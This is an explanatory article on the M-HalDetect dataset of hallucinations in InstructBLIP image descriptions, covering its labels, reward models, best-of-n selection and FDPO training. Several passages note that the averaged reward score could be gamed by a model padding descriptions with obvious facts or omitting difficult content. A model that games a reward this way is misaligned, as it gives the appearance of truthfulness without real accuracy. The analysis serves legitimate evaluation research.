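# M-HalDetect: a dataset of hallucinations marked within AI image descriptions

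## What is M-HalDetect, and how was it built?

M-HalDetect (short for Multimodal Hallucination Detection) is a dataset of about 16,000 image descriptions, written by an AI model, in which people marked which passages are true of the image, which are false and which only interpret it. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems, introduced it in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, a paper accepted for the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The researchers wanted labels detailed enough to train reward models, which score a description by how likely it is to be free of false content, and to train the description-writing model itself to make fewer mistakes.

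### Vision-language models and hallucination

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Developers usually build one by adding a component to a language model trained on text alone. This component converts images into a form the language model can process. The combined model can answer questions about a photograph or write a paragraph describing it.

These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write text that the image contradicts or does not support. They may mention an absent object, give an object the wrong attribute (calling a blue car red), or misstate a relation between objects (describing a cup as on a plate when it is beside it). Ziwei Ji and colleagues, in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), distinguish objects that are definitely not in the image from objects whose presence a viewer cannot verify. M-HalDetect has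 no separate label for the unverifiable ones. False descriptions matter most to people who cannot check them, such as users with visual impairments, many of whom would rather a description be correct than complete.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, introduced the model that wrote every description in M-HalDetect. InstructBLIP has three parts:

- An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features.
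- A Query Transformer, or Q-Former, condenses those features into a fixed number of vectors. It contains a set of learned queries that draw information from the image features, and it also takes in the user's instruction, so that the vectors carry what is relevant to the request.
- A language model, in this case the open model Vicuna, receives the vectors ahead of the instruction, as if they were extra words, and writes the answer.

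During instruction tuning (training on instructions paired with good answers), Dai and colleagues adjusted only the Q-Former and left the image encoder and the language model, Vicuna, frozen. Vicuna gets all its information about the picture from the Q-Former's vectors, and the tuning does not change the associations between words that Vicuna had already learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that InstructBLIP inherits the frozen language model's tendency to produce text with no basis in the image.

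Older captioning systems show how such expectations can produce errors. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) discusses a caption that wrongly placed a fork with a plate of broccoli. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted "fork" first. The tested systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that a language model would make.

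### What earlier measures left out

Before M-HalDetect, the main measures of hallucination in image descriptions covered only objects. The best known is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It measures the fraction of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and the fraction of sentences that contain at least one hallucinated object. For example, if a one-sentence caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph contains no bench, one of the three objects is hallucinated and the first fraction is 0.33. The second is 1 because the only sentence contains a hallucinated object.

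A program can calculate CHAIR because the measure relies on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large public collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with labels for the objects in each picture and captions written by people. Rohrbach and colleagues limited the measure to 80 types of object and used a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. They needed both the labels and the captions because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers often leave out plainly visible objects.

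In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Yifan Li and colleagues criticised CHAIR because its results change with the wording of the instruction and favour short captions. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), scores a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image. POPE is more stable, but it does not test what a model writes when it describes an image freely. *ZINA* (2026), a work on detecting and correcting hallucinations, also points out this limit.

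Both measures miss many kinds of error. If a description calls a blue car red, or puts it on the wrong side of the road, CHAIR counts no error because the car is in the image. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had people judge claims about objects, their attributes, their relations and what is happening in the scene. InstructBLIP was a demanding test of whether these broader judgments mattered, because Li and colleagues had found that it hallucinated objects less than other recent models. Gunjal and colleagues still estimated that about 30 percent of its text was hallucinated.

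The dataset does not record what kind of mistake each passage contains. Describing a dog that is not in the image receives the same label as getting a colour wrong. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark for hallucination detectors, sorts errors into categories such as object, attribute, number, location and relation.

### Images, prompts and descriptions

Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation split (val2014), roughly a tenth of its images. They avoided COCO's training images because many vision-language models learn from them and might repeat memorised text instead of describing the picture. The concern applied to InstructBLIP, whose training data included captions for about 82,000 COCO images.

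Gunjal and colleagues then needed a prompt for each image. They began with short instructions, such as "Describe the following image," from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of synthetic conversations about images. InstructBLIP's answers showed little variety, and they suspected this was because the model had trained on the same material, including its 23,000 detailed captions. They added longer prompts of their own, which request colours, shapes, textures, objects and any people present. Some also request the mood of the scene, and one requests an analysis of its "composition, atmosphere, and narrative." For each image, they drew a prompt at random from the combined pool.

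These prompts probably influenced what there was to label. Asking for mood or narrative encourages statements that can't be checked against the image, and asking about "any people present" invites a sentence about people even when there is little to report.

InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions per image, using a temperature of 1.0 and nucleus sampling. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is: at 0 the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1.0 it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Nucleus sampling excludes the least probable words from the draw. The temperature of 1.0 makes the four descriptions differ, but it also makes errors more likely, as Gunjal and colleagues report that InstructBLIP is least prone to hallucinate at temperature 0. The share of false text in M-HalDetect therefore depends on this fairly loose sampling as well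 as on InstructBLIP itself.

The authors split the data by image, with 3,200 images and their 12,800 descriptions for training, and 800 images and their 3,200 descriptions for validation. All four descriptions of an image stay in the same set, so no image used to train a detector is also used to validate it.

### The four labels

Gunjal and colleagues used human annotators because they had found that GPT-4, when judging image descriptions, often missed hallucinations and penalised correct text. At the time, developers could not send images to GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface, so it had to work from captions and the coordinates of objects. The ten annotators worked on RAPID, Scale AI's labelling platform. To qualify, each had to pass a training course with at least 85 percent accuracy on example tasks.

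An annotator saw an image with its four descriptions and assigned labels to spans, which are continuous stretches of words. One sentence could contain several spans with different labels.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist, their descriptions are right, and the image supports any relation between them |
| Inaccurate | An object does not exist, its description is wrong, or an interpretation of the scene is implausible |
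| Analysis | Reasoning or interpretation that is subjective and not visually grounded in the image |
| Unsure | A last resort for spans that the annotator cannot place under another label |

The boundary between Analysis and Inaccurate depends on plausibility. A guess about why people have gathered in a square can count as Analysis if the picture makes it believable, and as Inaccurate otherwise. Annotators had to judge this themselves, with no object in the image to settle it.

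One of the paper's examples describes a van in a garage. The annotator marked as Accurate both the opening, about a "large white van" parked indoors, and a later statement about newspaper clippings on the van's surface. The description ends with "another person standing near the van," watching the work. That sentence is Inaccurate because there is no second person. The description also suggests that the van is undergoing "some sort of refurbishment or repainting process." Under the definitions, a guess like this about the purpose of what is visible belongs to Analysis as long as the scene makes it plausible.

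Another example, a description of a busy city street, shows why M-HalDetect labels parts of sentences rather than whole ones. One sentence says that there are buildings on both sides of the road, which can be checked against the image, and that they create "a scenic urban environment," which is an opinion. A single label would fit only half of the sentence. The prompt had also asked about any people present, and the description contradicts itself in a later sentence, stating that no people "are specifically mentioned in the image" and then that people are visible in a crowd crossing the street. The crowd may well be there, but the first half of that sentence makes little sense as a statement about a photograph, and none of the four labels fits it neatly. InstructBLIP often ends its descriptions with a subjective sentence, here a remark on the "hustle and bustle" of urban life, so the Analysis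 label appears regularly in the data.

### How the marking rules affect the data

Marking every word would have been slow, so Gunjal and colleagues let annotators skip a few words when a sentence contained many spans. Unmarked words count as Accurate. Annotators sometimes skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features."

Under this default, an error that an annotator overlooked enters the dataset as Accurate text, not as missing data, and a model trained on the labels learns to treat it as accurate. The default also adds filler to the Accurate class, which always makes descriptions look somewhat more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues define the hallucination rate as inaccurate words divided by all words, excluding Analysis spans. If a 20-word sentence has five inaccurate words and three words of filler, its rate is 25 percent with the filler and 29 percent without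 it.

Annotators following these definitions can also disagree about how much text to mark. If a description mentions "a red car parked by the kerb" and the car is blue, one annotator may mark only "red" while another marks the whole phrase. Both have found the same error, but the first has marked one word as inaccurate and the second has marked seven. These count as very different results in any measure based on word counts, and in any test where a detector has to find where a hallucination begins and ends.

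Gunjal and colleagues plotted the percentage of each sentence that annotators had marked as Inaccurate, and found that few sentences were marked only in part, rather than entirely or not at all. InstructBLIP may tend to invent whole sentences, as with the second person by the van, or annotators may have marked more text than necessary around small errors. The plot does not show which explanation is correct. In either case, for false statements, fine-grained labels make a difference in fewer sentences than the design might suggest.

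### Agreement between annotators

There is little evidence on how consistently people apply the labels. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled the descriptions of the same ten images, a quarter of one percent of the collection, and compared their results class by class. They disagreed on some individual words, especially on whether a word was Accurate or Inaccurate, which is the distinction the dataset is meant to capture. They knew the purpose of the labels far better than the ten annotators who produced the data, so their agreement may well be higher than the annotators'.

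In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), who are also at Scale AI, use the results reported by Gunjal and colleagues to estimate agreement at about 86 percent. At that rate, a second reader would label roughly one span in seven differently. The estimate probably rests on the ten-image comparison, in which case it is no more reliable than that comparison. It also covers only the choice of label for a given span. Whitehead and colleagues expect further noise in where spans start and stop, and they observed that some spans include neighbouring punctuation while others do not. Their own tests therefore accept a predicted span that overlaps sufficiently with the annotated one, rather than requiring an exact match.

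### The released version

The public dataset has 14,143 descriptions by Whitehead and colleagues' count, 1,857 fewer than the 16,000 in the paper. They count 10,979 in the training set and 3,164 in what they call the test set, which Gunjal and colleagues use for validation.

Nearly all of the shortfall is in the training set, which lacks 1,821 descriptions, or 14 percent. The test set lacks only 36. The released training set has 10,979 descriptions, which is not a multiple of four, so at least one photograph must have lost only some of its four descriptions. Neither team explains the difference, and there appears to be no other public explanation. Results from the released data and those in the original paper are therefore based on somewhat different training sets.

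All the text is in English. Scale AI's annotations are under a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, so anyone may share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit.

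## How well do reward models trained on it detect and reduce hallucinations?

Gunjal and colleagues trained several reward models on M-HalDetect. Their best sentence-level model correctly classified about 79 percent of sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Using one of the reward models to pick the most truthful of 64 descriptions cut InstructBLIP's hallucination rate from 29 percent to 13 percent, but this requires generating 64 descriptions for every one that a user sees.

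### Turning InstructBLIP into a detector

A language model computes a vector at each token (a word or piece of a word), and its final layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's final layer with a classification head, a small layer that instead outputs probabilities for two or three labels. They kept the other weights as a starting point because earlier work had found that a reward model trains more reliably and generalises better when it starts from the model whose text it will score.

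Training then works as follows:

1. The model processes the image, the prompt and the whole description in a single pass.
2. A standard language-processing library splits the description into sentences, and the label of each sentence goes on its last token.
3. The researchers mask all other positions, so that predictions there have no effect on training.
4. At each labelled token, a cross-entropy loss measures the error. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower it.

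The label goes on the last token of a sentence because the language model works from left to right, and the vector can't reflect the entire sentence, along with the image and the preceding text, until that point. The design follows *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, with a prediction after the step's last token.

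### From spans to sentences

M-HalDetect labels spans, so the researchers needed a rule for converting these into sentence labels. They labelled a sentence Inaccurate if it contained any Inaccurate or Unsure span. One wrong colour in a sentence of 20 words therefore counts as much as a sentence about a person who does not exist. Most sentences in the dataset fall entirely under one label, which limits how much information the rule discards.

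The researchers trained two versions. The two-label version merges Analysis, the label for subjective interpretation, into Accurate. The three-label version keeps Analysis separate.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on the original spans, with each label on the last token of its span. These models receive the annotators' span boundaries during testing as well as training. A newly written description has no marked spans to show at which tokens to take a prediction, so only the sentence-level models could be used for best-of-n sampling, which scores new descriptions. They regard the span-level results as an upper bound for a detector that must find the spans itself.

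### Classification results

The table shows validation results for the models in which the researchers trained the whole language model along with the classification head. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases of that label that the model finds).

| What the model scores | Labels | Accuracy | F1 score |
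|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Two | 79.2% | 78.37% |
| Sentences | Three | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Spans with given boundaries | Two | 83.92% | 83.22% |
| Spans with given boundaries | Three | 77.2% | 76.93% |

Spans are easier to classify than sentences, probably because a span holds one kind of content while a sentence can mix several. The given boundaries may also help, because a span that ends mid-sentence probably marks where the annotator saw a change from true to false, or from fact to opinion.

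The three-label models do worse in part because people also find it difficult to distinguish Accurate from Analysis. In an early version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report that two of them gave the same label to 83 percent of words, and they expected a reward model's performance to level off near that figure. The two-label span model already performs at about that level. This does not mean it is as good as a human annotator, because the 83 percent measures agreement on single words using the full set of labels, which is harder than sorting whole spans into two classes.

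The researchers also varied which parts of the model they trained. Training the whole language model gave the highest F1 score in all four settings, but usually by a small margin. For sentences with two labels, the F1 score was 76.9 percent when they trained only the last three layers and 78.2 percent when they trained only the Q-Former, the component that passes image information to the language model. With three labels, the Q-Former version fell to 62.7 percent, against 70.8 percent for the full language model. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the drop came from training the Q-Former, which is near the start of the network, together with a new, randomly initialised head at the end. Training the head alone gave the worst results, which suggests that the vectors InstructBLIP computes for writing do not separate true from false statements well enough by themselves.

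More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The F1 score was 0.7144 with a quarter of the training data, 0.7387 with half and 0.7414 with all of it, so the first doubling added 2.4 percentage points and the second only 0.3. The researchers trained the model's last three layers for this test, but they do not report whether it used two or three labels or whether it scored sentences or spans, and its result on the full data matches none of their main results. The small gain from the second doubling suggests that the 14 percent of training descriptions missing from the public release should make little difference to a detector of this type.

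### Scoring a whole description

To compare descriptions, the researchers gave each one a score. For each sentence, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that it contains no hallucination, then averaged these values across the description. Zero is a perfect score, and higher scores are worse.

If a description has three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20, which average 0.51. A description with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 scores 0.16, so best-of-n sampling would choose it. Most of the 0.51 comes from the sentence at 0.3, because the logarithm makes a single doubtful sentence raise the score sharply.

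Because the score is an average, a reward model that uses it can reward padding. If the first description gains a fourth sentence with a 0.99 probability of being true, its score improves from 0.51 to 0.39 (lower is better), although the doubtful sentence is still there. This is an inference from the formula, and Gunjal and colleagues did not measure it. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the steps instead of averaging their logarithms, which slightly penalises longer answers. Their method would lower the description's score from 0.216 to 0.214, where higher is better.

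In the researchers' first experiments, the two-label model rated hallucinations as poor, as intended, but rated subjective text as very good. They think this is because recognising a harmless opinion is much easier than verifying a factual claim. A remark about a street's lively atmosphere is rarely false, so the model can score it with more confidence than a claim that there are three cyclists on the left. Choosing the highest-scoring descriptions would then favour those with more opinion and less information.

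Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the three-label model for best-of-n sampling and reported that it did not have this problem. A separate Analysis label may not remove the incentive completely, however. If the score for "no hallucination" includes the probability of Analysis as well as that of Accurate, a confident opinion still earns a good score.

### Best-of-n sampling and the human evaluation

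In best-of-n sampling, InstructBLIP generates n descriptions of an image and the reward model selects the best. Gunjal and colleagues tried 16 and 64 descriptions. They also selected the worst of 64, to see how much InstructBLIP's answers vary and whether the reward model could identify the bad ones. In one example, the reward model flagged sentences about motorcycles and chairs that were not in the picture. It also flagged an interpretation of the nonexistent motorcycles, that the "additional motorcycles add to the excitement of the race."

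The reward model's own scores cannot show that the method works, because selecting descriptions by those scores raises them by design, so the researchers needed an independent judge. Other teams at the time commonly asked GPT-4 to rate descriptions, but its ratings depended on the order of the answers. In 2023 it also received captions and coordinates instead of images, and these often failed to convey how objects interact.

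People therefore labelled descriptions of 50 new COCO images, following the M-HalDetect instructions. The truthful share in the next table is one minus the hallucination rate.

| InstructBLIP descriptions | Reward model score (lower is better) | Truthful share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Best of 16 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 0.53 |

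The reported 55 percent reduction compares the baseline with best-of-64 sampling, which lowers the hallucination rate from 0.29 to 0.13. Best-of-16 sampling lowers the rate by 38 percent, so the early version of the paper overstates the result when it describes 16 samples as enough to cut the rate in half.

This test is fairly strict because the baseline uses temperature 0, InstructBLIP's most truthful setting. Best-of-n sampling needs candidates that differ, so it has to draw them at a higher temperature, where the average description is worse. Selection had to make up for that loss before it could improve on the baseline.

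A model with an accuracy of 71.4 percent on sentences can still greatly reduce hallucinations, probably in part because some of its mistakes confuse Accurate with Analysis, and these do not let false statements through. The score also combines several sentences, so individual errors partly cancel out. With 64 candidates, the reward model only has to find one good description and doesn't need to rank the other 63 correctly.

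Gunjal and colleagues report a strong correlation between the reward model's scores and human ratings. The early version of the paper gives both scores for eight sets of InstructBLIP descriptions, four of them from versions of InstructBLIP trained directly on the labels. Across the average scores of these eight sets, the correlation works out at about −0.94, which is negative because lower reward scores are better. A correlation between averages is weak evidence of how reliably the model ranks two descriptions of the same image. The gap between the best-of-64 and worst-of-64 sets is better evidence, because both sets come from the same model and differ only in which descriptions the reward model selected.

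The researchers give no confidence intervals, and 50 images is a small sample. If the truthful share typically varies by 20 percentage points between descriptions, an average over 50 descriptions has a standard error of almost 3 points. Under that assumption, the 16-point gain from 0.71 to 0.87 is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The 5-point difference between the best of 16 and the best of 64 is less certain, although the reward model's scores also show steadily smaller gains as the number of candidates grows.

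The evaluation also does not show how much useful detail the selected descriptions contain. Gunjal and colleagues knew that a model that writes nothing never hallucinates, and they excluded Analysis from the hallucination rate so that opinions could not lower it. But obvious facts can still lower it: if 20 of a description's 100 words are inaccurate, adding 25 words of such facts reduces the rate from 20 to 16 percent. Padding a description this way or leaving out everything difficult would improve both the reward model's score and the human measure.

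### Other vision-language models

The reward model was initialized from InstructBLIP's weights and trained only on its descriptions, so it might have learned patterns specific to that model instead of a general ability to compare text with images. To test this, the researchers used the reward model to select among descriptions by two other vision-language models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl.

| Model | Truthful share at baseline | Truthful share after selection | Fall in hallucination rate |
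|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.834 | 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.476 | 0.707 | 44% |

For LLaVA, the hallucination rate falls from 0.195 to 0.166, the 15 percent reduction that the researchers report. This is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, about the size of the standard error in the rough calculation above, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. LLaVA had fewer errors to remove, and its errors may also have been of kinds that are rare in InstructBLIP's text.

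The result for mPLUG-Owl is much larger, but the published figure is wrong or at least unexplained. Gunjal and colleagues report a 57 percent reduction in the abstract of the AAAI paper, but their own table implies a fall from 0.524 to 0.293, which is 44 percent. Someone may have mistaken the share of hallucination that remained, 56 percent, for the share removed, though this is a guess. A 44 percent reduction is still considerable, and it shows that the detector is of some use beyond the model it came from. The reduction brought mPLUG-Owl to roughly the level that InstructBLIP reaches with no selection.

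### The cost of selection

Best-of-n sampling requires InstructBLIP to write n descriptions and the reward model to score each one, which Gunjal and colleagues consider too slow for a product. They present the method mainly as an estimate of what reinforcement learning could achieve by training InstructBLIP to write descriptions that the reward model scores highly. They did not carry out that training. Any flaw in the score would also matter more there, because InstructBLIP could learn to pad its descriptions, whereas best-of-n sampling only selects from descriptions it already writes.

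Later work has reduced the computation that selection requires. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), the vision-language model writes several possible next sentences, a reward model picks the best, and the description continues from there. When choosing among whole descriptions, one bad sentence can spoil an otherwise good candidate, but this method discards only that sentence. With a later version of LLaVA, choosing among five candidates per sentence produced fewer hallucinated objects than choosing among 30 complete descriptions. The reward model was trained on other datasets, but the one trained on M-HalDetect also scores each sentence and could in principle work the same way.

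The delay is also smaller than the number of candidates suggests, because a graphics processor can generate many of them in parallel. Mañas and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 seconds for an ordinary description and 14.78 seconds with 30 candidates per sentence, 11 times as long. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.05 to 4.53 percent, but the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned also fell, from 81.3 to 76.0 percent. The hallucination rate in the M-HalDetect evaluation does not measure this kind of loss.

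Another way to save computation is to revise only the phrases that look doubtful. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a small reward model to check each phrase and revise those with low scores, which lowered InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated objects from 8.4 to 4.4 percent on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. Developers can also do the selection once, during training, so that the model later needs to write only one description per image. In *ViGoR* (2024), a reward model trained on human assessments, together with an object detector, selects the best of several descriptions, and the vision-language model then trains on a refined version of it.

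## How does FDPO train on labelled spans, and what did it achieve?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labelled spans, using a method they call fine-grained direct preference optimization (FDPO). They wanted the model to write a more truthful description in a single attempt, without selecting from several. In its best setting, FDPO cut the hallucination rate from 29 to 17 percent, about as much as choosing the best of 16 descriptions did. The result depended heavily on how training treated the Analysis label, and FDPO lacks part of the mathematical justification that the method it adapts has.

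### Why DPO needs pairs

FDPO is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt x with two answers, one of which a person preferred. DPO compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model π_ref. For any answer y, the comparison gives a log-ratio:

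r(x, y) = log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This is zero if the answer is as probable as before, positive if it has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. The loss for a pair is:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ] )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

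Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. The model that best meets this goal multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and then divides by a normalising term Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

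R(x, y) = β × r(x, y) + β × log Z(x)

Estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation because it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. DPO avoids this by assuming that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so the term cancels. It doesn't cancel when there is only one answer.

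### From pairs to single spans

M-HalDetect contains no preferences between descriptions, so Gunjal and colleagues treated each labelled span as a training example of its own. In FDPO, y is the span and x is everything before it: the image, the prompt and the description so far. The loss is:

FDPO loss = −log σ( β × k ), with k = r for a preferred span and k = −r for a dispreferred one

The experiments use a β of 0.5. FDPO treats Accurate spans as preferred and Inaccurate spans as dispreferred. Analysis spans are either dispreferred or neutral, depending on the experiment, and training skips neutral spans. The printed formula gives neutral spans a k of minus infinity, which would make the loss infinite if applied literally, but the accompanying text is clear that training ignores them. Because spans do not overlap, one forward pass through a description gives the probabilities for all of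 its spans.

| Span | r | Probability compared with before training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or Inaccurate | 0 | Unchanged | 0.693 |
| Accurate | 1 | 2.7 times as high | 0.474 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | 2.7 times as high | 0.974 |
| Inaccurate | −2 | About one seventh | 0.313 |

Every span starts with a loss of 0.693 because the model and the reference are identical before training. The loss then falls as r moves in the right direction, but by less and less. Once an Inaccurate span has reached r = −2, the gradient pushing r lower is about half as large as it was at the start.

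The formula also requires a much larger change per token in short spans than in long ones, because a span's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A 20-token invented sentence reaches r = −2 if each token becomes about 10 percent less probable, but a one-token span, such as a wrong colour, has to fall to a seventh of its former probability to reach the same value. If an annotator marked a whole phrase because of one wrong colour, training also lowers the probability of the true words around it.

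### The missing normalising term

Gunjal and colleagues present FDPO's loss as a modification of DPO's and do not derive it from the reinforcement-learning objective. DPO's derivation does not seem to carry over, although this is an inference from the formulas and the paper does not discuss it. In DPO, log Z(x) cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same x, but FDPO scores each span without such a pair. Omitting log Z(x) therefore amounts to assuming that it is zero at every point in every description.

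A simplified example shows what Z(x) would do. Suppose β is 0.5 and a description can continue in only two ways, an accurate one with a reward of 0.5 and an inaccurate one with a reward of −0.5. If the original model already chooses the accurate continuation 90 percent of the time, the ideal model chooses it 98.5 percent of the time, and r for that continuation is just 0.09. If the original model chooses it only 10 percent of the time, the ideal model chooses it 45 percent of the time, and r is 1.51. The label is the same in both cases, but the second requires a much larger change. Z(x) accounts for this difference, whereas FDPO's loss measures r from zero in both cases.

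The omission changes how strongly training adjusts each span's probability. Training still makes Accurate spans more probable and Inaccurate ones less probable, which may be enough in practice.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues later studied the same problem in text-only models in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024). They also say that the normalising term cancels in DPO because one reward is subtracted from another. For data with one rated answer per prompt, they train a second function alongside the model to estimate that term.

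Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) partly defend losses like FDPO's in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They proved that if a good and a bad answer share a prompt, the sum of their separate losses is always greater than the DPO loss for the pair. Lowering the sum therefore also limits the DPO loss. With the values in the table, an Accurate span at r = 1 and an Inaccurate one at r = −2 have a combined loss of 0.787, while the DPO loss would be 0.201. But the proof gives little support to FDPO, because FDPO's x includes all the preceding text, and two spans in M-HalDetect rarely follow exactly the same text, except at the start of descriptions of the same image. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the plain loss also did worse than DPO. Subtracting a common offset from the rewards, midway between the averages for good and bad answers, improved it markedly and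 in some cases made it better than DPO.

### Comparison with KTO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the best-known method for learning from unpaired labels, about six months after FDPO. With the method's default weights, the loss is 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting point. To calculate it, the researchers match prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

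KTO's reference point, z₀, discourages crude solutions. If a model makes good answers more probable through a change that raises r for nearly everything, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. FDPO fixes its reference point at zero, so it lacks this safeguard. KTO doesn't fully replace the missing Z(x) term either, because, as Richemond and colleagues point out, it uses one z₀ for a whole batch while Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt.

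Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the two features of KTO's loss that FDPO's loss lacks. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, the form that DPO and FDPO use, lowered them by 9.4 and 11.0 points. The model then scored 43.2 and 42.5, close to DPO's 44.1 and 40.0. These tests changed one feature at a time in a text-only model, so they do not show how much KTO's loss would have helped InstructBLIP.

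The choice of function could matter for M-HalDetect because some of its labels are wrong. With −log σ, training pushes the model hardest on spans where it disagrees most with the label. KTO's push fades when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the label, so examples that look mislabelled have little effect on training, but difficult examples with correct labels may have little effect too. An error that an annotator missed counts as Accurate by default, so FDPO would push the model hardest towards that error when the model had learned to avoid it.

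### Training and results

Gunjal and colleagues trained only InstructBLIP's Q-Former and its final layer, the language head, for at most five passes through the data. Early attempts to train the entire language model were unstable and overfitted badly.

The early version of the paper also reports training the language model's last three layers. Descriptions from this version scored 0.87 on the reward model, where lower is better, compared with 0.97 for the original InstructBLIP and 0.48 for the version with a trained Q-Former. Changing how the model takes in the image may therefore help more than changing how it writes, but the three-layer version was not rated by people, and different training settings might have improved it.

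People labelled descriptions of the same 50 images used to evaluate best-of-n sampling. The last column compares each hallucination rate with the original InstructBLIP's rate of 0.29 at temperature 0.

| Version | Temperature | Truthful share | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original InstructBLIP | 0 | 0.71 | – |
| FDPO, Analysis ignored | 0 | 0.83 | 41% lower |
| FDPO, Analysis ignored | 1 | 0.75 | 14% lower |
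| FDPO, Analysis dispreferred | 0 | 0.70 | 3% higher |
| FDPO, Analysis dispreferred | 1 | 0.58 | 45% higher |

The 41 percent reduction reported in the paper's abstract comes from the temperature-0 row, although the researchers say they sampled FDPO's descriptions at temperature 1. The comparison is fair because the baseline also uses temperature 0, and a 12-point gain is probably too large to be chance, even with 50 images.

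The 14 percent figure compares the FDPO model at temperature 1 with a baseline at temperature 0. The researchers report no results for the original InstructBLIP at temperature 1 without selection, so the effect of FDPO at that temperature is unknown. It is probably larger than 14 percent, because the original model also makes more errors at higher temperatures. The four-point gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

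At temperature 0, FDPO's truthful share is 0.83, about the same as best-of-16 sampling (0.82) and somewhat below best-of-64 (0.87). After FDPO training, the model writes only one description per image and needs no reward model. Gunjal and colleagues expected some gap because best-of-n sampling can choose from anything InstructBLIP writes, while FDPO learns only from the descriptions in the training set.

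### Why penalising interpretation backfired

At temperature 0, changing how Analysis is treated makes a difference of 13 points, more than the entire gain over the original model. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP's end-of-text token often follows a subjective closing sentence, so training against that sentence also makes the model less likely to stop there. It keeps describing the image and, after covering the obvious contents, starts describing things that aren't there.

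Recent work on other models makes this explanation more plausible. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, raised the probability of the end token in LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, without any training. The model stopped earlier, named fewer objects and hallucinated less. Making the model stop later could well have the opposite effect. However, Gunjal and colleagues only suspect this explanation, and a simpler cause may also contribute. When Analysis is dispreferred, training gives harmless opinions and false statements the same negative signal, which may make it harder for the model to learn what was wrong with the false ones.

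FDPO's success therefore depended on the separate Analysis label. If annotators had only marked whether the image supported the text, opinions would have fallen into the negative class and the method might have achieved nothing.

### Fewer errors or less detail?

Gunjal and colleagues read the new descriptions and found them slightly more generic than before and possibly less precise. They took this as a hint of overfitting to the training objective. The hallucination rate does not penalise omissions, so some of the 41 percent reduction may come from InstructBLIP including less detail.

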